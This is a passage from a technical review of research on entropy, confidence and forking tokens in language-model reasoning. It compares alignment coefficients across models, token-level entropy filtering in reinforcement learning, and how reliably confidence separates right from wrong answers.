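Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call the missing condition the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. It says that, on average, the reasoning a model has written so far carries some information about the true answer, however far along the model is. In symbols, as they first published it in April 2026:

I(A; C₁…Cₖ | Q) ≥ εₖ > 0 for every k ≥ 1

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. A is the true answer, C₁…Cₖ are the first k tokens of the model's reasoning, and Q is the question. The joint distribution pairs each question's true answer with the reasoning the model writes for that question. A single token may add no information, as is usual in filler phrases, provided that the reasoning up to that point is informative as a whole.

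If the assumption holds, the uncertainty left after k tokens equals the uncertainty at the start minus the information gathered since, so entropy becomes a gauge of progress. It also limits how accurate anyone can be. With N possible answers, where N is more than two, the best possible guess from the reasoning so far is wrong with probability

P(error) ≥ (H − log 2) / log(N − 1)

where H is the entropy of the true answer given that reasoning. In the three-answer example, taking the starting probabilities at face value, H is 1.08 and the bound comes to 0.56. The best guess is the first answer, which would be wrong with probability 0.60, so the bound is fairly tight. After the step towards the second answer, entropy is 0.61, which is less than log 2, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. A model can't be reliably right while its reasoning leaves the true answer very uncertain. Low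 entropy only removes that obstacle.

For a question with one right answer, the formula gives zero mutual information however good the reasoning is. The numbers of pens Ana bought and gave away already fix the answer at 26, so given the question, there is no uncertainty about A for reasoning to remove. Taken literally, the assumption then fails on every such problem. It makes more sense for a reader who knows the question but can't solve it, because the reasoning tells that reader something about the answer. The proposition about entropy and the right answer, like the experiments, avoids this problem because it uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

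### Why training should matter

The assumption probably holds for people's written reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues draw on language research suggesting that writers with limited memory and attention set information down piece by piece. Each part of a worked solution then narrows what can come next, including the answer.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate such text by minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the training text and its own distribution. The team prove that if the text's reasoning is informative about its answers, the reasoning of a model close enough to the text will be informative about the model's answers too. The theorem leaves open how close a real model has to be. More importantly, it concerns only how informative the model's reasoning is about its own answers, correct or not, so a model that reasons smoothly to 36 pens satisfies it.

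Pretraining can't close this gap, according to the paper, because next-token prediction on a general corpus has no particular true answer as its target. A model can learn to write coherent text that sounds like reasoning but doesn't lead towards the truth. Supervised fine-tuning on questions with worked reasoning and correct answers does have such a target, because it trains the model to produce steps that make the correct answer more probable. Reinforcement learning with verified rewards then strengthens the reasoning that ends correctly. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning makes the assumption hold, and the paper claims only that fine-tuning makes it more likely to hold.

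When the assumption fails, a model's answer entropy may drop to zero on a wrong answer. The paper presents this as a formal description of hallucination, expected mainly on unfamiliar or adversarial questions and after weak supervision. The theory covers only tasks with a definite final answer, which excludes creative writing, for example.

### The test on open models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues say plainly that they don't test the assumption directly, because it concerns a joint distribution of true answers and model reasoning that they can't observe. They test one of its expected consequences, which is that entropy and the right answer's surprisal (its negative log-probability) should fall together. For each trace, they estimate both at regular checkpoints from 16 continuations and compute the correlation across checkpoints, which they call the alignment coefficient:

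ρ = corrₖ [ H(A | q, c₁…cₖ), −log p(a* | q, c₁…cₖ) ]

They then average ρ over traces. A positive value means the model grows more certain as the right answer becomes more probable, and a negative value means it grows more certain as the right answer becomes less probable, as in the step from 0.40 to 0.15. If none of the 16 continuations gives the right answer, the estimated surprisal is infinite, so the calculation needs a cap, and the choice of cap will affect the result.

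The April version of the paper covered eleven models on GSM8K, on SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems with varied wording) and on ARC (multiple-choice science questions). In this table of coefficients, "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning and "RL" for reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
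| Gemma-2-2B-it | SFT | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Base | −0.36 | 0.42 | −0.37 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-it | SFT | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-it | SFT | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-7B | SFT | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | SFT+RL | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT | SFT | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
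| Olmo-3-7B-Think | SFT+RL | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

A revised version extends the test to sixteen models and adds problems from MATH. Its coefficient for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K rises from −0.32 for the base model to 0.76 after instruction tuning. The coefficients for Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.2-3B rise by about as much, and on GSM8K and ARC both go from negative to clearly positive. The evidence that fine-tuning changes the coefficient is strong for these three models.

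On GSM8K, answer entropy also distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones well before the end of the reasoning in models with high coefficients, but only weakly in models with negative coefficients.

The team also shuffled the tokens of the reasoning before estimating the answer probabilities. The coefficients for the four models tested fell from between 0.52 and 0.80 to between −0.13 and 0.02, so the length of the text alone doesn't produce the pattern. This is a fairly weak control, though, since shuffling would ruin good and bad reasoning alike.

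The Qwen models fit the training-stage explanation badly. Qwen2.5-3B scores 0.68 on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, higher than four of the fine-tuned models in the table, and another Qwen base model in the revised version scores 0.78. The team think Qwen's pretraining text probably contained more reasoning. That is plausible, but it would mean that the score depends on how much correct reasoning a model has seen, and that the stage of training is only a rough guide to that amount.

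The effect of reinforcement learning is also unclear. Olmo-3-7B-Think is the only model in the table with matched versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and its coefficient was 0.07 to 0.11 lower afterwards on all three datasets. Some of that drop may be noise. In the team's rerun with 32 continuations, the coefficients of the four models moved by up to 0.09, and Qwen2.5-3B-it went from slightly below DeepSeek-R1-Distilled to well above it (0.83 against 0.71). Differences of about 0.1 between models are too small to interpret.

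### Whether the coefficient measures accuracy

The coefficient may largely reflect how often a model is right. When a trace settles on an answer, entropy ends near zero, but surprisal ends near zero only if the answer is right and ends high if it is wrong. The correlation between them will therefore usually be positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Averaged over traces, the coefficient is then high for a model that solves most of the questions and low for one that solves few, whether or not the model's confidence helps distinguish right traces from wrong ones.

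This would explain the Qwen results without appealing to alignment. In the Intuitor experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B was already far better at mathematics than the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B. It would also explain why all three base models in the April table have positive coefficients on SVAMP, whose problems are short and elementary, and why LLaMA-3.2-3B gained nothing there from instruction tuning. Computing the coefficient separately for right and wrong traces would help settle the question. If the wrong traces also had positive coefficients, entropy would be staying high when the model went wrong, as it must for a confidence reward to work.

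A high coefficient also doesn't guarantee that right traces are more confident than wrong ones, because the coefficient is measured over the course of one trace, while a confidence reward compares finished traces. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-Math model's wrong traces on SVAMP had higher average confidence than its right ones, even though the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math has a coefficient of 0.80 on that dataset. The two results use different confidence measures, which may explain the discrepancy, but training methods would use something closer to the measure that gave wrong traces higher confidence.

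The released models in the table differ in much more than their stage of training, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues add a controlled experiment to the revised version, fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B themselves. Starting from a single set of weights removes differences in pretraining. Gemma-2-2B also had the lowest GSM8K coefficient in the April table, which gave it more room to improve than any other model. The experiment can show that fine-tuning can raise the coefficient, but not that fine-tuning is necessary, and the Qwen base models suggest that it isn't.

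Another appendix in the revised version examines model size. Among the Llama models, size seems to matter much less than instruction tuning. The 3B and 8B base models score −0.36 and −0.32 on GSM8K, while their instruction-tuned versions score 0.58 and 0.76. The 3B and 8B models come from different Llama releases, so the size comparison is rough.

### The MATH results and the token limit

The pattern does not hold on MATH, where many of the sixteen models have coefficients near zero or negative, including some with high coefficients on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled has a coefficient of 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH, while Qwen2.5-14B-it has 0.73 on MATH.

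Difficulty is the obvious explanation. When a problem is beyond a model's ability, the model's reasoning carries little information about the right answer, so it becomes certain of a wrong one. This explanation is reasonable for the small models, and it fits the possibility that the coefficient follows accuracy. If it is correct, fine-tuning makes confidence informative only on problems the model can often solve, and rewarding confidence would do harm on the hard problems where extra training would be most useful.

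Problem difficulty is a much less convincing explanation for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports about 91% accuracy on MATH500 for a 7B distilled version of R1, after it was trained to write shorter reasoning. The alignment test used only the algebra problems in MATH, and algebra was Qwen2.5-32B's best subject in Guo's study, at 95% correct. A model that can solve about 90% of MATH500 should not find the benchmark's easiest subject too hard.

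The test's limit on length is a likelier cause. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cap generation at 600 tokens. Even after being trained to be brief, the R1 model in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* used about 2,000 tokens per MATH500 problem, compared with about 430 on GSM8K. Without such training, the reasoning is much longer. *DLER* (2025), which also trains R1 models to be brief, reports that its 7B model averaged 2,405 tokens over five mathematics benchmarks, 69% less than the original, so the original must have averaged nearly 7,800.

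Limits like this have a large effect on reasoning models. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, found that 91% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on MATH-500 were unfinished after 2,048 tokens, and 55% after 4,096. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 37% of the traces finished. Of these, 99% were right, compared with 32% of those that were cut off. A distilled R1 model showed the same pattern.

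A length cap can also turn the coefficient negative while the model is reasoning well. The alignment test assigns any output without a readable answer to a "null" answer. Suppose that early in a trace all 16 continuations hit the cap before answering. They all count as the same null answer, so the estimated entropy is zero, and so is the right answer's estimated probability. Later in the trace, four continuations reach the right answer and 12 still hit the cap. The right answer's estimated probability is now 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. When eight reach the right answer, the figures are 0.5 and 0.69. Entropy rises while the right answer's surprisal falls, so the correlation is negative even though the trace is making steady progress.

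This is an inference from the set-up, and only a rerun with a much higher limit could confirm it. In its favour, it accounts for a value as extreme as −0.77 and predicts that the same model will do well on GSM8K, where its reasoning is shorter. It may also apply to other models, since the algebra solutions Guo collected from Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 1,300 tokens. But Qwen2.5-14B-it scored 0.73 under the same limit, so the limit can't have ruined the measurement for every model. The MATH results are therefore poor evidence about difficulty until someone separates its effect from the limit's. Other measurements by subject and difficulty don't depend on this test.

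### Instruction tuning and reasoning in other tests

Experiments on code give some independent support for the claim that fine-tuning can reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder tended to be more confident in failing programs than in working ones. Instruction tuning reversed this pattern, although it also made the model more confident in the programs that failed.

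Two other comparisons are less favourable to instruction tuning. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares base and tuned models from three families on three reasoning benchmarks and finds that tuning raises confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, with or without a chat template. These findings are compatible with the results on DeepSeek-Coder, because a badly calibrated model can still rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. Overconfidence that is the same for every trace cancels out in GRPO's scoring, though it would mislead someone who relies on the model's stated confidence.

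But training can't be the only condition, because the link can reverse within a single trained model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long reasoning phase, using the same weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question in each mode, across five benchmarks. For the 8B model, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness when the reasoning phase was off and error when it was on.

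Reasoning also made the wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. It rose with reasoning in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on MATH-500. The questions that the reasoning mode gets wrong are fewer and probably harder, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The probability still rose in all nine combinations with enough questions to compare.

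This is close to what Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' proposition allows for, since they hold that reasoning can narrow a model's answers whether or not it is heading for the right one. In the same experiment, reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the sampled answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Answer entropy can therefore fall both because the model solves more questions and because it agrees with itself more on the questions it gets wrong. The reversed log-probability is harder to reconcile with the training explanation, which would predict a reliable link between confidence and correctness in a model with this much post-training. Saturation may partly explain the reversal. After several thousand tokens of reasoning, nearly every final answer is highly probable given the preceding text, so the small remaining differences may depend more on how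 the answer is written than on whether it is right.

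## The view that reasoning turns on a few uncertain tokens

Most of the confidence measures described so far give one score to a whole trace or its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Tsinghua University, examine single tokens instead. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, they argue that most of a trace is routine and that the direction of the reasoning depends on a small minority of "forking tokens", which the model generates when it is uncertain what should come next. If they are right, a reward for low entropy at every token would act most strongly on the tokens where the model most needs to keep several continuations possible.

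### How entropy is spread over a trace

Wang, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B work through the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in its long reasoning mode, at a temperature of 1. They recorded the entropy at each of more than a million tokens and found that it was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them and above 0.672 at 20%. If only two tokens are possible, an entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a split of about 99.9 to 0.1, and 0.672 to a split of about 60 to 40. So for about half of the text, the model put nearly all the probability on one token.

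A trace's average entropy therefore comes almost entirely from its uncertain tokens. In this sample, the more certain half of the tokens added at most about 0.005 to the average, while the most uncertain fifth added at least 0.134. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) also reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total. It treats the average as a rough count of the transition words in a trace. If so, a trace can look unconfident because the model changed course often while writing it.

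Wang, Yu and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times, then examined the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high-entropy group included "wait", "however" and "unless", which signal a change of direction; "since", "because" and "thus"; and words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The low-entropy group was mostly word endings, fragments of source code and pieces of mathematical expressions. In the pen problem, 36 is nearly certain after "3 × 12 =", but the next sentence could begin with "Then", "So", "Wait" or "Ana". Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities before it draws a token, so "wait" scores high because the model could easily have written something else there.

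Other groups see the same pattern. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, connectives have the highest entropy and suffixes, code and formula parts have the lowest. *HTPO* (2026) describes the low end in much the same way. Some of this neatness comes from filtering, though. *Mitigating Overthinking* kept only complete English words in its list of frequent high-entropy tokens. *ARES* (2025), a method for adjusting how long a model reasons, goes further and counts a high-entropy token only if it is on a list of reasoning words that a GPT model helped to compile. The list leaves out single letters, digits and placeholders, which carry little meaning. Such a list is needed because high entropy also picks out tokens other than words like "however".

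### Changing the temperature at uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues first tested whether these tokens matter by changing how they were sampled. They gave Qwen3-8B one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another at positions below it. They then varied one temperature while holding the other at 1, and measured average accuracy on the two AIME sets. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense. They conclude that it helps to keep the high-entropy tokens uncertain.

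Much of this outcome follows from how temperature works. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split becomes 69–31, but a token with 99.9% probability becomes only slightly more likely, so the text hardly changes. At a temperature of 2, the 60–40 split becomes 55–45, while the 99.9% token drops to about 97%. Over a thousand such tokens, slips would rise from about one to about 31. Lowering the temperature at near-certain tokens would therefore do little and raising it would do damage, regardless of which tokens determine the reasoning.

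Lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens made Qwen3-8B perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, improved Qwen-32B's scientific programming by lowering entropy during generation. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Qwen3-8B was writing very long traces. Low temperatures can make long texts repetitive, which would reduce accuracy even if the model chose well at each uncertain token. Still, the Qwen3-8B result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that a more certain next token is better.

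### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The main experiment concerns training with verified rewards. The team started from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the starting model and allows larger increases in a token's probability. It also skips groups of traces that are all right or all wrong. In ordinary training, every token in a trace inherits the trace's score Aᵢ, and the update makes the token more or less likely accordingly. Wang, Yu and colleagues added a filter. Leaving out the limits on step size, the contribution of token yₜ in trace i becomes

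1[Hₜ ≥ τ] · Aᵢ · ∇ log p(yₜ)

The first factor is 1 if the entropy at that position is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The team set τ separately for each batch so that 20% of its tokens got through. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question. In this table, scores are percentages and lengths are in tokens:

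| Base model | Tokens updated | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | Average of six benchmarks | Average response length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.58 | 26.25 | 54.23 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.42 | 42.92 | 64.39 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 | 5,849 |
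| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.54 | 56.67 | 70.69 | 7,227 |

Discarding four fifths of the learning signal did not hurt the 8B model, and it improved the larger models. The top-20% rule scored higher in 17 of the 18 model-benchmark pairings. The biggest gain, 11.04 points for the 32B model on AIME'25, is about three more problems out of 30. That model also gained 7.71 points on AIME'24 and between 0.1 and 2.9 points on each of the other four benchmarks. It had little room to improve on MATH500, at 94%, but its smallest gain was on Minerva, where it scored only 46%.

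The filtered models also wrote longer answers, by 24% at 32B, 61% at 14B and 37% at 8B. Length may explain some of the gain on hard problems. When the team raised the limit on response length from 20,480 tokens to 29,696 and continued training the 32B model, its AIME'24 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12. But length can't explain all of the gain, because the 32B model gained most even though its answers lengthened least.

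Wang, Yu and colleagues also varied the share of tokens they updated. The 8B model reached similar accuracy with 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. The researchers describe accuracy as largely insensitive to the exact share within a reasonable range, so the case for 20% is weak. The sharpest contrast came when they updated only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The 8B model's accuracy then fell substantially, even though it was learning from four times as many tokens as with the 20% share.

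The 32B model, trained only on mathematics, also did better on LiveCodeBench's programming tasks when its updates covered only the most uncertain 10% or 20% of tokens than when they covered all of them. The accuracy curves were noisy, so the team smoothed them before comparing. Evidence from outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B initially got about 1% of the training problems right, so the team fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B before starting reinforcement learning. Updating only the most uncertain tokens still gave higher scores, but both versions scored so low on AIME'24 that the team finds the result less convincing. They also caution that the best share of tokens to update might differ in other settings.

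### Why a fifth of the tokens can be enough

When an update raises the probability of a drawn token, the gradient on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p(yₜ). This factor is 0.4 for a token with a probability of 0.6 and 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999, which makes the second gradient 400 times smaller. The model therefore learns almost nothing at positions where it is nearly certain of the next token, except on the rare occasions when the sampler draws an unlikely one. Removing these positions from training should do little harm, and a model trained only on them should learn little.

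This arithmetic probably explains much of the 8B model's result, and it would hold even if uncertain tokens had no special role in choosing a direction. It doesn't explain all of it, because the lower 80% includes the roughly 30% of tokens with entropy between 0.01 and 0.672, which carry some signal. It also doesn't explain why the larger models improved without the weak signal. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that updates to low-entropy tokens reduce exploration, meaning the variety of reasoning a model tries during training. Average entropy stayed higher with the 20% filter than with the other shares, which fits their suggestion but is only a correlation.

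Training with verified rewards also seems to change most of a model's next-token distributions very little. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after such training and found large changes at only a small subset of positions. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that after 1,360 training steps, the most uncertain positions in their 14B model (the top 20% by entropy) overlapped by 86.67% with those of the base model.

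Later methods agree that tokens differ in how much they teach, but several reject a filter based on entropy alone. One line of work warns that low-probability tokens cause unstable updates, and such tokens occur mostly at high-entropy positions. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, try to reconcile this with the 80/20 result by using a score that relates the drawn token's probability to the entropy at its position:

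RSI = 1 + log p(yₜ) / Hₜ

A token with average log-probability for its position scores 0, and a less likely one scores below 0. When two tokens split the probability 60–40, the likelier one scores 0.24 and the other −0.36. When the split is 99.9 to 0.1, the likelier one scores 0.87 and the other about −870. Lv and colleagues keep only tokens with scores in an interval around 0, so they drop both the predictable tokens and the extremely unlikely ones.

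They report 2 to 3 points more accuracy than GRPO on AIME and AMC problems for Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with shorter responses. They also report consistent gains over the 80/20 rule. These results are evidence against selecting tokens by entropy, but all three models are smaller than the 8B model, on which the 80/20 rule barely helped. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) trains on both low-entropy and high-entropy tokens, under different constraints, to preserve what the base model already knows.

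### The role of the answer key

In all the 80/20 training runs, an answer key determined which traces to reinforce, and entropy determined only where in each trace the reinforcement took effect, so the procedure did not favour a trace for being uncertain. A correct trace written with great confidence gets a positive score, which makes its few uncertain tokens more likely. A wrong trace full of "wait" and "however" gets a negative score, which makes those words less likely in that context.

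The result therefore shows where learning happens under verified rewards. It is not evidence that the more uncertain of two traces for the same question is more likely to be right, which is the comparison a confidence reward depends on. Nor is the finding that training raised entropy most at the positions where the 14B base model was already most uncertain, because it compares a model before and after training. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that DAPO's looser limit on probability increases also tends to raise entropy at such positions.

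### From uncertain to decisive

The word "fork" implies that the options lead to different places. Entropy can't establish that, but it does set a limit. Let A be the answer that the model will eventually give, c the reasoning so far and H(p) the entropy of the next token. Then

I(A; yₜ | q, c) ≤ H(p)

On average, seeing the next token can't reduce uncertainty about the eventual answer by more than the token's entropy, so a token with an entropy of 0.01 can reduce it very little. High entropy allows a larger reduction, but the token may still provide no information about the answer.

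Suppose that, in the pen problem, the model has written 3 × 12 = 36 and is equally likely to begin the next sentence with "Ana" or "She". The token's entropy is 0.69 nats, which puts it in the top fifth, but the choice doesn't affect the answer. Now suppose the model is equally likely to write "Subtract", which always leads to 26, or "Answer", which always leads to 36. The entropy is the same, but this choice determines the answer.

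The limit also applies only on average. A model may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing 37 after "3 × 12 =", and when it does, that token ruins the solution. A long trace has thousands of such near-certain positions, so together they can matter even though each one is unlikely to change the outcome.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often uncertain tokens belong to phrases that look like planning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. These included "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted any token inside one of these phrases as planning and every other token as execution.

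More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but planning tokens made up less than 10% of that group. Wang, Xu and colleagues think many of the other high-entropy tokens reflect different ways to phrase a sentence or set out a calculation without changing the line of reasoning.

The 10% figure depends heavily on how planning tokens are defined. If over half of them fall in the top 30% of tokens by entropy, and they make up less than a tenth of that group, then they can be at most about 6% of all tokens. Even if every planning token had high entropy, they would fill no more than a fifth of the top 30%. The phrase list is also incomplete by design, since the team aimed for precision, and a token that selects one formula over another might decide the answer without being on the list. The figure is good evidence that high entropy is a poor marker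 of explicit planning language, but it probably understates how many uncertain tokens matter.

The team also trained models with a method called HICRA, which gives planning tokens extra weight. It raises a planning token's score Aᵢ by 20% of its absolute value, which strengthens the credit in correct traces and softens the penalty in wrong ones. All other tokens still count in full. On Qwen3-4B-Base, HICRA beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points over six mathematics benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gain was about half a point, and HICRA did worse than GRPO on two of the six. The main comparisons don't include the top-20% rule, so it is unclear which way of choosing tokens works better.

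Their account of training also gives routine tokens a larger role than the 80/20 study does. Early in training, models mostly became more certain of calculations and other procedural steps. Their planning phrases became more varied later. The early phase was short or missing in the stronger models. The team also had GPT-4o sort the errors in failed solutions, and planning and strategy errors fell more over training than other errors. This supports the idea that choosing the right direction matters most once a model can calculate reliably, although the team proposed the error types themselves and relied on a model to apply them.

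### Finding the tokens that change the answer

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that studies of token importance can be purely correlational when they rank tokens by some score. A more direct test is to replace a token, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how individual tokens affect the final answers of GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. They had the model write one answer to a question. At each token, they took up to ten likely options with a probability of at least 5%, inserted each in turn, and generated 30 continuations from each. They used these to estimate the distribution of final answers at every point in the text, then used a statistical model to find change points, where this distribution shifted abruptly. The paper defines forking tokens by their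 effect on the outcome, not by entropy.

Many responses had no change point in an experiment that used 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share with at least one was 63% for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for MMLU, 32% for HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), 30% for AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), 27% for GSM8K, 7% for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flipping task. In most of the responses without a change point, the model stayed confident in one outcome throughout.

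When turning points occurred, they often fell on words that planning research would ignore. On a question about an American actress born on a particular date, the model favoured the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until its 34th token, where it wrote "Mia" and became almost certain of a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Its confidence was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so its confidence in the finished answer did not reflect the earlier doubt. In a physics question, the decisive token was a digit, with a 54% chance of 9 and a 29% chance of 8. The model's equation pointed to 8.9, but it wrote 9.8. In a GSM8K problem with the answer 21, one turning point was a choice between an opening parenthesis, which led most often to $3,528, and the word "by", which led most often to $504. Both are wrong, so a token can change the answer without changing whether it is correct.

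The team also estimated the chance that a response would finish without the sampler drawing any token that substantially shifted the outcome. The average ranged from 13% to 33% across tasks. These figures are probably too low. The coin-flipping task averaged 20% despite having no change points, and with only 30 continuations per option, random differences may look like real shifts. The method also takes a lot of compute, using about a million tokens for each response analysed.

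Bigelow and colleagues examined only options with a probability of at least 5%, so they could hardly have found a decisive token at a near-certain position. Their study shows that some uncertain tokens are decisive and that these can be names, digits or punctuation. A direct test of the 80/20 view would pick high-entropy tokens at random and count how many change the answer. Neither this study nor the next was designed to do that.

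*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures the importance of whole sentences in the reasoning of a 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. It uses one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences, for each of ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For every sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it. They defined the sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers after the original sentence and after replacements with a different meaning.

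Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, affected the answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or calculated. In one problem, the model had to count the binary digits of the hexadecimal number 66666. It was at first on track to answer 20 because it counted the leading zero, and its expected accuracy fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and expected accuracy jumped. It then reached the right answer, 19.

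This is the best causal support for the 80/20 picture, since backtracking sentences often begin with words like "wait", which have high average entropy. But Bogdan and colleagues classified sentences by function, not entropy, so their results fit the planning-token account at least as well. The study is also small, and its results depend on the choice of problems. On a question that a model solves half the time, some sentences will almost certainly affect whether the answer is right, while on one that it always solves, none can.

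Bogdan and colleagues also interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately. This test reversed the ranking, and calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because resampling measures how a sentence changes the steps that follow, and a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. Interrupting the model removes those later steps, so the answer only becomes available once the model has done the calculation.

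*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also forces an answer, but from a shortened trace. Six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma and Qwen3 families each had to answer from a fraction of their own finished reasoning, made up of high-entropy, low-entropy or randomly chosen sentences. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether to keep high-entropy or low-entropy sentences, and few had included a random baseline. Over the full range of fractions, high-entropy sentences did worse than random ones for every model on both AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles. Low-entropy sentences did worse than random ones in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though some of the gaps were tiny.

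Choosing single tokens gave a different result in mathematics, where low-entropy tokens beat random ones because they included digits. Digits have low entropy because the model has few options for the next token when the text calls for a number, but they carry much of the content in mathematics. Without the number tokens, the low-entropy selection did worse than random. In a further test, the kept tokens retained their internal activations from the full trace. Numbers alone, at 10% to 20% of the text, then recovered almost the full accuracy on AIME 2025, while high-entropy tokens showed no comparable improvement. On graduate-level science questions, every selection did about as well as random.

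This is evidence against the idea that the uncertain parts of a trace hold its content, but they may still steer the reasoning. Once "wait" has led a model to correct a mistake, the model can answer from the corrected number and no longer needs the word.

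## How well confidence separates right from wrong across subjects and difficulty

A confidence reward gives each reasoning trace a single score, wherever in the trace the uncertainty lies. Whether the reward helps depends on how often correct traces score higher than incorrect ones in a model not yet trained on confidence. The case for confidence rewards depends on this happening fairly reliably in most subjects. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect how often it happens to vary with the model and its training, though their alignment coefficients don't measure this directly.

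### The link by subject

The most comparable figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who collected 512 answers per question from each of five reasoning models, using questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Averaged over the models, self-certainty had a within-question AUC of 0.62 on AIME 2024, 0.64 on AIME 2025 and 0.58 on GPQA. So given one right and one wrong trace for the same problem, the model is more confident in the right one about three times in five.

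GPQA's AUC may be lower partly because its questions are multiple choice with four options. A model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and a lucky trace probably looks much like a wrong one. But for guessing alone to lower the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, about two fifths of the right answers would have to be lucky, which seems too many. The ranking of the subjects also depends on the measure. With negative entropy, GPQA scores slightly higher than AIME (0.55 against 0.52 and 0.53), and all three values are close to chance.

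The differences between models are larger. Self-certainty had a within-question AUC of 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, 0.66 for the small Gemma 4 E4B, 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.57 for Gemma 4 26B and 0.53 for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, a confidence reward would separate right from wrong answers barely better than chance.

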